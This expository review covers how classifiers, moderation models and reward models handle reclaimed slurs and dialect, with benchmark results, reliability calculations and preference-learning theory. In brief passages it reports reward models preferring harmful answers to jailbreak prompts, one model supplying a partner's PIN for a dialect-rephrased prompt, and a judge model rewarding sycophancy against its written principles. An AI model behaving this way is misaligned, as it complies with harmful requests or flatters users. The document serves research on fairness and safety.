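Matched pairs make it harder for a classifier to pass by reacting to one word. The tester writes a reclaimed use and an insult that differ as little as possible, and counts the pair only if the classifier gets both right. A classifier that flags every post gets half of the posts right but none of the pairs. If the classifier receives information about the speaker, a pair can also be the same sentence attributed to two different speakers.

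Testers should also report results for each word, because a good average can hide very poor results for one slur. A stricter test is to remove every post containing a particular word from the training data, then test the classifier on those posts. A classifier that has only learned which words are usually friendly will do badly on a word absent from its training data.

### HateCheck and the Reclaimed Hate Speech Dataset

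An early test with contrasting sentences came from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 test sentences, mostly from templates. The set includes 144 sentences that express hate with a slur, such as "You are just a [slur] to me", and 81 that use a slur in a reclaimed way, such as "I'm the freshest n-word in the room". The researchers tested two classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, and two commercial systems:

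| System | Hateful slurs flagged | Reclaimed slurs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First BERT classifier | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Second BERT classifier | 41.0% | 66.7% |
| Perspective | 66.0% | 71.6% |
| SiftNinja | 50.0% | 81.5% |

Every system flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. The two sets contain different mixes of slurs, which may explain part of the difference in rates, but no system showed any sign of distinguishing the two uses.

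HateCheck is designed to be easy for people to label. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful, and they removed 173 sentences whose labels were disputed or that shared a template with a disputed sentence. Their annotators agreed very closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. Yet the non-hateful label for "I'm the freshest n-word in the room" still depends on assuming that the speaker is reclaiming the slur, because the sentence doesn't identify its speaker. A classifier passes only if it labels the sentence non-hateful without that information.

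A later version, *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), uses a language model to write the sentences. Another program checks the reclaimed ones by testing whether each text is about "myself" or "us". This filter is sensible for self-description, but it would probably reject "Happy birthday, you ridiculous f-word!", which is about a friend.

*Hate Speech Detection and Reclaimed Language* (Zsisku, Zubiaga and Dubossarsky, 2024) introduced the Reclaimed Hate Speech Dataset, which provides real posts instead of invented sentences. The dataset draws on Twitter, Reddit and television series, according to *Instruction for Participants* (Draetta, Ferrando and colleagues). *UniBO-FICLIT at MultiPRIDE* (Casazza, 2026) reports that further training on this dataset significantly reduced a hate speech classifier's false positives. This is encouraging, but a classifier can also reduce false positives by flagging less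 overall, so the result needs to be read together with the share of abuse the classifier still detects.

### MultiPRIDE

Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) organised MultiPRIDE, the first competition on recognising reclaimed slurs in several languages, and describe it in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*. They collected 4,983 social media posts, taking the English ones from the Reclaimed Hate Speech Dataset. They recruited 165 native speakers as annotators and tried to balance them by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+. For each post, five annotators judged whether the LGBTQ+ terms were "used in a reclaimed way", and the majority answer became the label.

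Nineteen teams trained systems on 60% of the posts and predicted the labels of the rest. For Italian and Spanish, they could also enter systems that used the writers' biographies. The organisers ranked the systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "reclaimed" and "not reclaimed".

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Labelled reclaimed | 346 | 221 | 147 |
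| Annotators | 30 | 65 | 70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro F1, text only | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| Best macro F1, with biographies | 0.902 | 0.738 | – |

### What does 0.642 mean?

Macro F1 doesn't start at zero for a useless program. Suppose a program always answers "not reclaimed" for the English posts. It is right about 1,564 of 1,711, so its precision for that answer is 0.914, and its recall is 1:

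F1 for "not reclaimed" = 2 × 0.914 × 1 ÷ (0.914 + 1) ≈ 0.955

A classifier that labels every post "not reclaimed" has an F1 of 0 for "reclaimed" because it never finds a reclaimed use. Its average F1 across the two classes is about 0.48, only 0.16 below the English winner's 0.642.

The winning system, described in *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE* (Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), gave Claude 4.5 Haiku a list of reclaimed terms and some similar labelled examples. The published precision and recall imply that it found only 22 of the 59 posts labelled reclaimed in the English test set and wrongly marked 45 others as reclaimed. Picking 67 posts at random would have found about six, so the system clearly did better than chance. But its accuracy was 88%, compared with 91% for always answering "not reclaimed".

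Reporting the results to four decimal places also overstates the precision of the ranking. The runner-up found one fewer reclaimed post than the winner and made one more false alarm. With only 59 reclaimed posts, the winner's recall of 37% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The competition didn't test a second panel of annotators, but the alphas allow a rough estimate of how well people would have done. The estimate assumes that the chance of an annotator calling a post reclaimed varies between posts according to a beta distribution, a common choice for this kind of data. For each language, the distribution is chosen to match both the alpha and the share of posts labelled reclaimed. Scored against the first panel's majority labels, a fresh panel of five would then get a macro F1 of about 0.89 for Italian, 0.75 for Spanish and 0.65 for English.

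These figures are very close to the winning scores, though they depend on the assumed distribution. The winners were also the best of about 20 entries in each language, so they probably benefited from some luck. A perfect system could do better than a fresh panel, because five people are a small sample. Even so, the low English score is only weak evidence that classifiers recognise reclaimed uses less well than the annotators did, because the annotators' labels were probably too unstable for any person or system to match closely.

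Macro F1 also combines missed reclaimed posts and false alarms into one score. The top-ranked system in Spanish found 52 of the 88 reclaimed test posts, with 28 false alarms. Alcántara and colleagues' system came ninth but found 80, with 116 false alarms. A platform that mainly wants to stop removing reclaimed posts might reasonably prefer the ninth-placed system.

A test would first need to examine the false alarms, the posts a classifier wrongly labels as reclaimed, because "not reclaimed" covers both supportive posts and insults. Mistaking a supportive post for reclamation does little harm, but mistaking an insult for it could leave abuse online. MultiPRIDE's labels therefore don't show what share of derogatory uses a system misses, which is the second error rate a moderator needs.

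### Shortcuts in the Italian posts

Italian was the easiest language by far, partly because some words strongly predict the label. Italian speakers sometimes swap two letters in a common slur for gay men to make "forci" or "forcio", which Casazza calls a community marker of pride. These spellings appear only in reclaimed test posts. By contrast, "trans" appears in 5 reclaimed posts and 451 others, so a system that labels every post containing the word "not reclaimed" will almost always be right.

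Suppose a program labels a post reclaimed whenever it contains one of the swapped spellings, the feminine form of the original slur, or "lella", a word for lesbians. Based on the published word counts, its macro F1 would be roughly 0.75 to 0.84, depending on whether two of the counts for the swapped spellings include the same posts. A short word list could therefore close most of the gap between the useless program and the winner.

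The teams' results fit this. Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026) came second in Italian with a score of 0.896, using a simple model that weighs words and short sequences of letters by how often they occur. Their paper, *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, concludes that reclaimed language in Italian social media relies heavily on explicit lexical signals. This is true of the competition's posts, but those posts are a special selection. Reclaimed posts in the training data were also much shorter than the others, averaging 127 characters against 216, so length is another cue unrelated to what the writer means.

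Relying on a word list can be legitimate. If Italians use "forci" almost only with pride, a good classifier should learn that. But it may learn nothing else, and then fail when bigots adopt the spelling or the community invents a new one. Casazza's own neural network system missed several reclaimed posts with the swapped spelling, probably because it broke the unfamiliar word into uninformative pieces. Holding out these spellings during training would show how much each system depends on them. MultiPRIDE didn't do this, and the same spellings appear in its training and test posts.

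The organisers' search method creates another shortcut. They searched first for slurs and other LGBTQ+ terms, then kept posts that also contained a word such as "pride", "rainbow", "rights" or "phobia". This favours people who talk about their identity in public over friends who tease each other. The birthday message above contains none of these words, so the search would have missed it. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that systems may learn such surface cues instead of recognising the intent to reclaim a word.

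The data contains few or no reclaimed uses of some words. The b-word appears in 52 English posts, none of them labelled reclaimed. A system could get all 52 right by treating every use of the b-word as not reclaimed, but it would then misclassify every post in which a drag queen reclaims the word.

### The post about cars

Ferrando and colleagues publish two English examples. One has the majority label "reclaimed", which is doubtful because its writer says they use the t-word all the time, but only about working on their cars. The writer adds that transgender people and drag queens are "too fabulous to have their descriptions abbreviated".

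The t-word here is short for a car's transmission, so the writer is using a harmless homonym and explaining why they don't use the slur for people. In the taxonomy that Kurrek and colleagues applied to Reddit comments, this would be a homonym or perhaps a discussion of the slur. The annotators may have responded to the friendly attitude, or they may have taken the post as an insider's joke. The second reading isn't absurd, but "not reclaimed" would be easier to defend than the label they chose.

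A similar problem arises with an Italian post whose writer asks whether people are afraid they will no longer be able to beat up and insult "f-words", with the slur in quotation marks. Crescenzi and colleagues list it among the reclaimed posts their system missed. The writer is clearly mocking homophobes, but mocking someone else's use of a slur is different from adopting it. Casazza, who also found this post hard to classify, argues from such cases that a yes-or-no label is too crude for reclamation.

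Two examples can't show how many labels are wrong, but each wrong label matters more than it would in a balanced dataset. If five of the 59 reclaimed labels in the English test set were mistakes, a perfect system would have a recall of only 92%.

One option is to clean up such labels automatically. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, trained a simple classifier to find posts whose labels looked unlikely and removed those posts from the training data. This method can remove obvious slips, but it can't distinguish a mistaken label from a correct label on an unusual post. An unexpected joke between friends could look as suspicious as the post about cars. Having people reread the suspicious posts would be slower but safer.

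### Why didn't biographies help?

Macro F1 was lower with writers' biographies than without them in 15 of the 24 cases where the same team or the organisers entered both kinds of run, although a biography should help if reclamation depends on the speaker. The largest improvement was 0.03 and the largest drop was 0.15.

One team blamed generic biographies such as "Music lover" or "Madrid". Another found that long biographies diluted the signals in the posts. Crescenzi and colleagues had the same trouble with hashtags, quotations and political slogans. Most teams attached the biography to the post, so the system had to learn which parts mattered from only a few hundred reclaimed examples.

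The labels may also hide some of the benefit of biographies. If annotators decided mainly from the text, a system that correctly used a biography to identify an outsider could be marked wrong. The results are therefore good evidence against simply attaching biographies to posts, but poor evidence that the speaker doesn't matter. A fairer test would use posts by speakers who had chosen to state their group, and would show annotators that information.

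### Moderation models with written policies

Some newer moderation models take their policy as text, so a platform can add an exception for reclaimed slurs without retraining the model. Chance and Chang tested this with ShieldGemma, a Google model that returns the probability that a post violates a given policy. They added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language isn't a violation, then compared the scores before and after.

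Adding the exception mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient and only partly helped it tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. Its F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the biggest gain in the audit, but the scores it gave fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the b-word, scores fell more for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones.

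ShieldGemma's F1 was higher with the exception, but still below that of a program that always answers "reclaimed". About 59% of the posts in the audit were labelled reclaimed, so that program would have an F1 of about 0.74 for that class. Each score needs its own baseline, because the constant answer to compare against was "not reclaimed" in MultiPRIDE and is "reclaimed" here.

Some moderation models can't take such an exception. WildGuard, which has a fixed policy, flagged every reclaimed post in the audit. The comparison is a little unfair because its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. But a platform that reused it for social media would have no simple way to correct the problem.

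Chance and Chang also examined the reasons five of the systems gave for their answers. When the prompt defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory", the systems reused words from the definitions, whichever answer they gave. Without the definitions, they more often mentioned features of the post, such as emojis or a playful tone. A moderator who reads "this does not express pride or camaraderie" may think the model has applied the policy carefully, when it may only have repeated the policy's wording.

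Neither this audit of older models nor Wang and Song's test of newer ones shows how well the latest models follow an exception for reclaimed slurs. A developer can test a new model by repeating the ShieldGemma comparison and checking whether scores fall for reclaimed posts but stay the same for derogatory ones.

### When the labels are disputed

The audit's most worrying result is that systems agreed least with the annotators about the n-word. But the annotators also disagreed with each other about it, so the agreement scores can't establish Chance and Chang's conclusion that current moderation fails Black users most, although it may well be true.

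One can calculate how much this matters. If each post has n annotators and their agreement is alpha, the reliability of their average answer is approximately:

reliability = n × alpha ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × alpha)

Reliability is the share of the variation in posts' average ratings that comes from real differences between the posts rather than from which annotators happened to answer. It ranges from 0, where the averages are noise, to 1, where they are completely dependable.

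| Labels for "reclaimed" | Annotators per post | Alpha | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPRIDE, Italian | 5 | 0.604 | 0.88 |
| MultiPRIDE, Spanish | 5 | 0.301 | 0.68 |
| MultiPRIDE, English | 5 | 0.155 | 0.48 |
| Chance and colleagues, b-word | 9 | 0.211 | 0.71 |
| Chance and colleagues, f-word | 6 | 0.096 | 0.39 |
| Chance and colleagues, n-word | 6 | −0.025 | about 0 |

The audit used the labels in the last three rows. Systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, but unreliable labels alone could produce that order. Even a system that understood every use of the n-word would be expected to agree with these labels at about chance level.

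The evidence that moderation systems treat the n-word harshly is stronger. Perspective gave every post containing it a fairly high score, and LlamaGuard 3, Meta's moderation model, flagged reclaimed uses of it at a high rate. A system that flags nearly every use of a word can't be distinguishing reclaimed uses from derogatory ones, whichever labels are correct. Tests with disputed labels can therefore reveal a failure this large, though they can't reliably rank two systems that differ by a few posts.

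A tester can get more information from the same annotations by comparing the system's score for each post with the share of annotators who called it reclaimed. The average squared difference between the two is convenient because its lowest expected value is known. Even a system that predicts the true share p for a post exactly has an expected squared error of p × (1 − p) ÷ n, because the n annotators are only a sample. For p = 0.6 and five annotators, that is 0.048.

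The tester should then compare the system with a program that predicts the average share for every post. On the English MultiPRIDE posts, a perfect system could remove only about 48% (the reliability in the table) of that program's squared error, so a system that removed 40% would be doing very well. With 20 annotators per post instead of five, the limit would rise to about 79%.

None of this corrects a mistake that most annotators share, such as the label on the post about cars. Testers should also calculate the error separately for in-group and out-group annotators, and for each assumed speaker if they collected both verdicts. They should do the same for posts on which annotators were unanimous, because a system's errors there are harder to justify.

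It also helps to read the posts on which the system and the annotators disagree most. When Chance and colleagues did this for Perspective, they found a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once that used the British slang word for a cigarette, which is spelled like a short form of the f-word. Another post paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. More training examples of the British meaning might fix the first error, but the system would have to recognise the song to avoid the second.

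## Recording speaker and community in preference and reward data

Unlike a moderation classifier, which only judges what people have written, a chatbot also has to reply. Developers use preference data to teach it which replies people like. Suppose a gay man asks a chatbot to polish a caption for his birthday photo: "Fifty today and still the loudest f-word in the choir." Reply A replaces the slur with "singer" and warns him that the original might offend people. Reply B tidies the caption and keeps the word.

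When an annotator picks one of the two replies, the usual preference record contains the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. It doesn't identify the annotator, and it identifies the user only if the prompt does. It also doesn't show how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen reply or, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, why they chose it.

### From choices to rewards

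A reward model gives each reply a score, r. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This probability is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If annotators prefer A to B with probability p, the best-fitting difference is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

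Now suppose that 20% of the annotators belong to the user's community, and that they mostly want the chatbot to leave his caption alone:

| | Share of annotators | Probability of preferring A | Reward difference, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community annotators | 20% | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Other annotators | 80% | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| Everyone pooled | 100% | 0.74 | +1.05 |

The pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and ln(0.74 ÷ 0.26) is about 1.05. The reward model therefore scores the cautious reply higher, even though the man's own community would choose the other reply nine times out of ten.

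More data of the same kind doesn't help. The pooled probability has a standard error of about 0.044 with 100 comparisons and about 0.004 with 10,000, so the extra data only brings the estimate closer to 0.74.

The next stage of training can make the imbalance much worse. Developers reward the language model for high-scoring replies and penalise it for drifting from its starting version, with a number called β setting the strength of the penalty. In theory, the optimal model multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(difference ÷ β). If the model initially gave each reply half the time and β is 1, it ends up giving A 74% of the time, just as often as the annotators chose it. If β is 0.1, the odds become roughly 35,000 to 1. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) tested models with a β of 0.1. Real training won't reach the optimum exactly, but a reply that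 won a quarter of the comparisons could still almost disappear.

### Four possible records

A developer could add fields to the record for the user's community and the annotator's. To see what each field contributes, suppose that half of the requests to polish a caption with the f-word come from gay users and half from straight users. Annotators can see which group the user belongs to, even if the record doesn't store it. Annotators from the gay community prefer the cautious reply with probability 0.1 for gay users and 0.9 for straight users. The other annotators prefer it with probability 0.9 for both groups.

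| The record includes | Reward difference the model can learn, A minus B |
|---|---|
| Neither field | +1.52 for everyone |
| The user's community | +1.05 for gay users, +2.20 for straight users |
| The annotator's community | 0 by community annotators' standards, +2.20 by the others' |
| Both | −2.20 by community annotators' standards for gay users, +2.20 in the other three cases |

Adding only the user's community makes the reward model score responses differently for gay and straight users. But it still gives the higher score to a response that corrects the gay man's caption, because it has learned what a mostly straight pool of annotators thinks of the way gay men talk. A developer who checked only that the scores changed with the user might wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

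Adding only the annotator's community has a different fault. It makes the community annotators seem indifferent to which reply the chatbot gives, even though they had strong and opposite preferences for the two kinds of user.

Only records that include both the user's community and the annotator's can show how a community views its own members' speech. These records are also the most expensive to collect. If 20% of annotators and 5% of users belong to the community, only one comparison in 100 has an in-group annotator judging a reply to an in-group user, and very few of those will involve a slur. The developer must still decide whose standards the chatbot should follow. There is a good case for following the community's standards on whether a gay man's joke about himself needs a warning.

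### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call information like this hidden context. It affects annotators' choices, but the reward model doesn't receive it. They proved that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can learn any set of scores.

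Borda count can give odd results when there are more than two options. Suppose there is also a reply C, in which the chatbot refuses to help with the caption, and the community now makes up 40% of annotators. The other 60% rank the replies A, B, C. The community ranks them B, C, A because its members prefer a plain refusal to a lecture.

| Reply | Preferred to the first alternative | Preferred to the second alternative | Average |
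|---|---|---|---|
| A (warns and replaces the word) | 60% (over B) | 60% (over C) | 60% |
| B (keeps the word) | 40% (over A) | 100% (over C) | 70% |
| C (refuses) | 40% (over A) | 0% (over B) | 20% |

Reply B wins even though most annotators rank A first. If the developer leaves out the refusal, A wins by 60% to 40%. So including a reply that nobody ranks first can make the community's favourite lose.

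This also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like B least, they would get the reply they wanted, because the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B.

Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy students. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This saves most students a little time but could lead a poorer student to miss out on college. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit of each reply from such comparisons when the context is hidden.

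Asking annotators to rate replies instead would show how strongly they feel. But people use rating scales differently, and someone who detests a reclaimed word could give every reply containing it the lowest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Recording who the annotators are at least lets a developer see whether strong feelings come from the people the word targets.

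### Reward models for more than one group

The simplest remedy is to give the reward model the annotator's group as an input. This requires annotators to report their group honestly, and it requires enough comparisons from each group. Other methods are designed to work without group labels.

Distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons in which some annotators were told to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The researchers didn't tell the model which instruction applied. In one version of the method, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and only 53% for the two combined. The drop shows that the method can detect missing context, but it doesn't identify that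 context, so developers couldn't use it to find out that the missing fact was, for example, the annotator's sexuality.

A developer can also use the range cautiously by judging each reply on its lowest plausible score. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 13.4% for the best cautious version. This caution could backfire with reclaimed words, because if some people strongly dislike reply A and others strongly dislike reply B, the highest-scoring reply might be a bland, evasive one that everyone finds slightly annoying.

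MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) groups annotators by their choices and fits a reward model for each group. It then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. In the caption example, if each group's two scores are centred on zero, the best compromise between A and B is to give each reply half the time, which is a strange way to treat the man with the caption. A third reply that kept the word he used and offered an alternative without a lecture might satisfy both groups better, but only if the model can produce it.

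The method needs several comparisons from each annotator and scores that are comparable across groups. Bradley-Terry scores aren't automatically comparable, because adding the same number to all of one group's scores doesn't change that group's predicted preferences. The sorting may also divide annotators by an irrelevant trait, such as whether they like long or short replies. A rule that protects the worst-served group would also protect a group of bigots unless someone excluded them.

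Variational preference learning, introduced by Poddar and colleagues in 2024, summarises each person's earlier choices as a short list of numbers and gives this list to the reward model along with the reply. Because it doesn't sort people into a fixed number of groups, it suits people who belong to several communities or disagree with their own. But the earlier choices have to be informative. A man's preference for short recipes doesn't indicate how he wants a chatbot to treat the f-word, and a new user has no earlier choices.

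### What can annotators choose between?

None of these methods can learn a preference that annotators never had a chance to express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people within each country wanted replies reflecting quite different values. The English replies of 21 language models were much more alike, and matched the values of only 41% of people. Developers typically have annotators choose among several replies sampled from such models, so the options are often nearly the same.

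If a model keeps a reclaimed slur in 2% of its replies to a request, four independent samples will include at least one such reply only about 8% of the time. In the other 92% of cases, annotators who want the word left alone can only choose the correction they dislike least.

Zhang and colleagues had a model write four replies at once and told it to represent diverse values. The share of sets that included a reply with traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. The more varied sets also made preferences easier to learn. In one test, the researchers trained a Llama model to favour traditional values, and a judge compared its replies with the original model's. The trained model won 49% of the time when trained on ordinary sets and 81% when trained on varied ones.

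GPT-4o was both annotator and judge in these training tests, so they show what a model can learn from consistent choices but not how real annotators would behave. Asking for "diverse values" also may not produce a reply that keeps the f-word, so a developer interested in reclaimed words would have to request one specifically.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues then used the varied options to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset. It is much larger than PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Unlike HH-RLHF, both datasets keep each annotator's choices separate.

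| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Links choices to individual annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Lists sexual orientation among demographics | No | No | No |

PRISM's participants came from 75 countries. They talked with models about subjects they chose and rated the replies from 1 to 100. Their profiles cover age, gender, ethnicity and religion, among other things, but not sexual orientation. A researcher could therefore compare religious and non-religious participants, but couldn't reliably identify gay participants unless they had mentioned being gay in their own words.

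PRISM's participants rated replies to their own messages, so one profile describes both the user and the annotator. This is valuable for reclaimed speech, because someone who typed a slur for their own group would also judge how the model responded. But few outsiders judge replies to an insider's message, or the reverse, so a developer can't separate the effect of who is asking from the effect of who is judging.

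Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, which is useful for studying disagreement. However, the researchers told the model that drafted the shared prompts to avoid sensitive subjects, including hate speech and civil rights. Reclaimed slurs are therefore unlikely to appear in the shared prompts, where they would be easiest to study, though annotators could still raise them in prompts they wrote themselves.

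A large dataset can also contain very few people from a small community. The published percentages imply that Community Alignment has about 80 Black annotators in the United States, and about a dozen annotators across all five countries whose gender is listed as "other". But annotators explained 44% of their choices in words. An explanation such as "it didn't lecture me" would help a developer understand the reason for a choice, which the Bradley-Terry model leaves out.

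PRISM also gives real evidence of majority default. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 people, each of which picked one language model for everybody. In the American sample, the models chosen by all-white panels appeared to serve the population better on average than those chosen by representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off. A higher average can therefore hide a loss for a minority, as in the caption example. The differences concern whole models and a wide range of topics, so they don't measure how much a majority default would harm reclaimed speech.

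### Audits of reward models

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American English, which they call African American Language. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse reply, and used translation rules to rewrite them in the dialect. The models picked the better reply about 4 percentage points less often in the dialect than in mainstream English. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

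Small grammatical changes sometimes had serious effects. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred a reply that gave a PIN when the prompt was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream version of a reply higher than its translation into African American English. But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, nine models scored the African American English version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Some of the apparent bias could therefore come from clumsy translation. Speakers of the dialect had rated one part of the translation method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The test on human-written texts was also limited, because most of the texts were tweets and the researchers had to score them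 without a prompt.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found that reward models scored words exclusive to African American English higher than words exclusive to standard English when the words appeared alone. In full reasoning problems, however, the models often penalised the dialect, depending on the task and the model. These results add to the doubt about any single score for a dialect, and testing a reclaimed slur by itself could be just as misleading.

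Ovalle and colleagues examined how preference training affects text about transgender and non-binary people. Their models used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. One can still calculate an implicit reward for any text from how much the training raised its probability. The researchers took 15,600 stigmatising sentences, such as one calling transgender people unfit for professional work, and paired each with the same sentence about men, women or another group that is not transgender or non-binary.

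An unbiased model would score each version higher half the time. The eight trained models scored the version about transgender or non-binary people higher in 51% to 92% of pairs, and seven were significantly above half. The prompt asked which group was "more likely", so the scores might partly reflect whom people usually insult in this way. The result would still be harmful, because text that repeats the stigma gets a higher reward.

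The preference data is one possible cause. Ovalle and colleagues searched the three datasets behind the models for a short list of terms such as "transgender" and "non binary". They found 1,043 examples in a collection of Reddit posts, 250 in HH-RLHF and 12 in the third dataset. Some Reddit examples were arguments about whether transgender athletes should compete, and some HH-RLHF examples contained insults, included to show a chatbot refusing. If identity terms appear mostly in arguments and refusals, a reward model has few chances to learn how people use them among friends.

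Neither audit tests reclaimed slurs separately, and Elle's comparison concerns dialect words in general. PRISM and Community Alignment weren't designed to test reclaimed slurs either. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could score replies A and B to the birthday caption, first with a prompt that identifies the user as gay and then with one that identifies him as straight. By the community's standards in the example, the difference between A and B should move from −2.20 to +2.20. The researcher would still need choices from real community annotators, since the score might change by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction.

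### Could written principles replace a vote?

Instead of letting annotators outvote each other, a developer can write down how the chatbot should behave and have a model judge replies by that document. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Documents that cover everything from flattery to politics are unlikely to settle every dispute about the f-word, so a developer would probably have to add something more specific:

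*If a user applies a slur to themselves or their friends without contempt, help with the request and don't comment on the word unless they ask.*

A principle like this doesn't depend on how many gay annotators a company hired. Anyone can read it and object to it, which is much harder to do with 200,000 comparisons. Community members can also write their own principles. They needn't be specialists, since PRISM's participants each wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave.

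But someone still decides whose principle to adopt. In the Italian survey, a few LGBT+ respondents thought nobody should use reclaimed slurs, and they might want the chatbot to say so. The principle's effect also depends on how the model interprets it. A model trained mostly on the majority's choices may classify every slur as contemptuous, and so rarely apply the written exception.

*From Constitutions to Control* gives a reason to take this worry seriously. The study had Gemma, a Google model, use guidance from Claude's constitution to choose between replies. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight.

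The researchers could see this because their reward model used a rubric, which scored each reply on a list of named behaviours, multiplied each score by a weight and added the results. They could then refit the model and require that undesirable behaviours never have a positive weight. For reclaimed words, the rubric could include "corrects a user's word for their own group". If that item had a positive weight, the developer would know that the model was rewarding replies that lecture users.

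However, the rubric has to include the right items. *From Constitutions to Control* notes that a reward model has less capacity to learn a bias from information the rubric leaves out. For the same reason, it would have difficulty learning a useful distinction that is missing from the rubric, such as who is speaking. A developer also has to decide which behaviour is desirable before fixing whether an item raises or lowers the reward. The researchers left this open for two items about political arguments, and an item about correcting an in-group user might need the same treatment until the community has been asked whether such correction is desirable.

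### The assistant as speaker

So far the user has been the one speaking. When a chatbot produces a reclaimed word itself, it is less obvious whose word it is. Three kinds of reply are worth separating:

| What the chatbot does | Reply to the man with the birthday caption | Whose word is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the word | Treats the caption as a proud joke and suggests a better rhythm | The user's |
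| Repeats the word | Returns an edited caption with the f-word still in it | The user's, since he will post it |
| Adopts the word | Wishes the "f-word" a happy birthday in its own voice | The chatbot's, or the company's behind it |

Understanding a reclaimed slur requires no licence to use it, so there is little reason to withhold that understanding from anyone. Repeating the word is like the work of a human editor, who can correct a gay author's memoir without claiming to be gay. Whether a chatbot should repeat it depends on the request, since a user might want help polishing an insult. It is much harder to justify a chatbot using the word as its own. A chatbot has no sexuality or race, has never been the target of the slur, and can't belong to the group in the way most theories of reclamation require. Outsiders who are accepted as users of the word usually gain that acceptance from friends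 who know them, whereas a chatbot talks to millions of strangers.

A user might invite the chatbot to use the word, perhaps by asking it to play a drag queen in a story. The character is then the speaker, and readers understand the word much as they would in a novel. This seems a reasonable exception, but it isn't a good reason for the chatbot to start using the word because it has guessed that the user is gay.

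*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how people react to assistants that use their own variety of English. It describes two experiments, with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched short videos and answered difficult questions about details, with suggestions from two simulated assistants, one using standard American English and the other using the participant's own variety. GPT-4 had written the suggestions in advance, and the researchers kept only phrases that at least four of five people recognised as the intended variety.

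Speakers of African American English preferred the standard assistant, trusted it more and found it less frustrating, though most of these effects were small. Speakers of queer slang had no significant preference overall. The slang assistant felt more like a social presence to them but also frustrated them more.

Participants' comments help explain the mixed result. One wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Another thought the assistant was mocking LGBT people, and a third pointed out that even people who use queer slang don't use it constantly. A Black participant disliked the idea of AI using such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. This participant regarded the people behind the assistant as part of the speaker.

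The experiments weren't about reclaimed slurs, and the suggestions used a lot of slang for a factual quiz. A more restrained assistant, or one helping to write a drag show, might be better received. But the experiments do show that people who use a variety of language don't necessarily want a machine to reply in it. This complicates Mire and colleagues' finding that reward models favour mainstream replies even to prompts in African American English. Some speakers of the dialect may prefer such replies, provided that the model interprets their prompts correctly.

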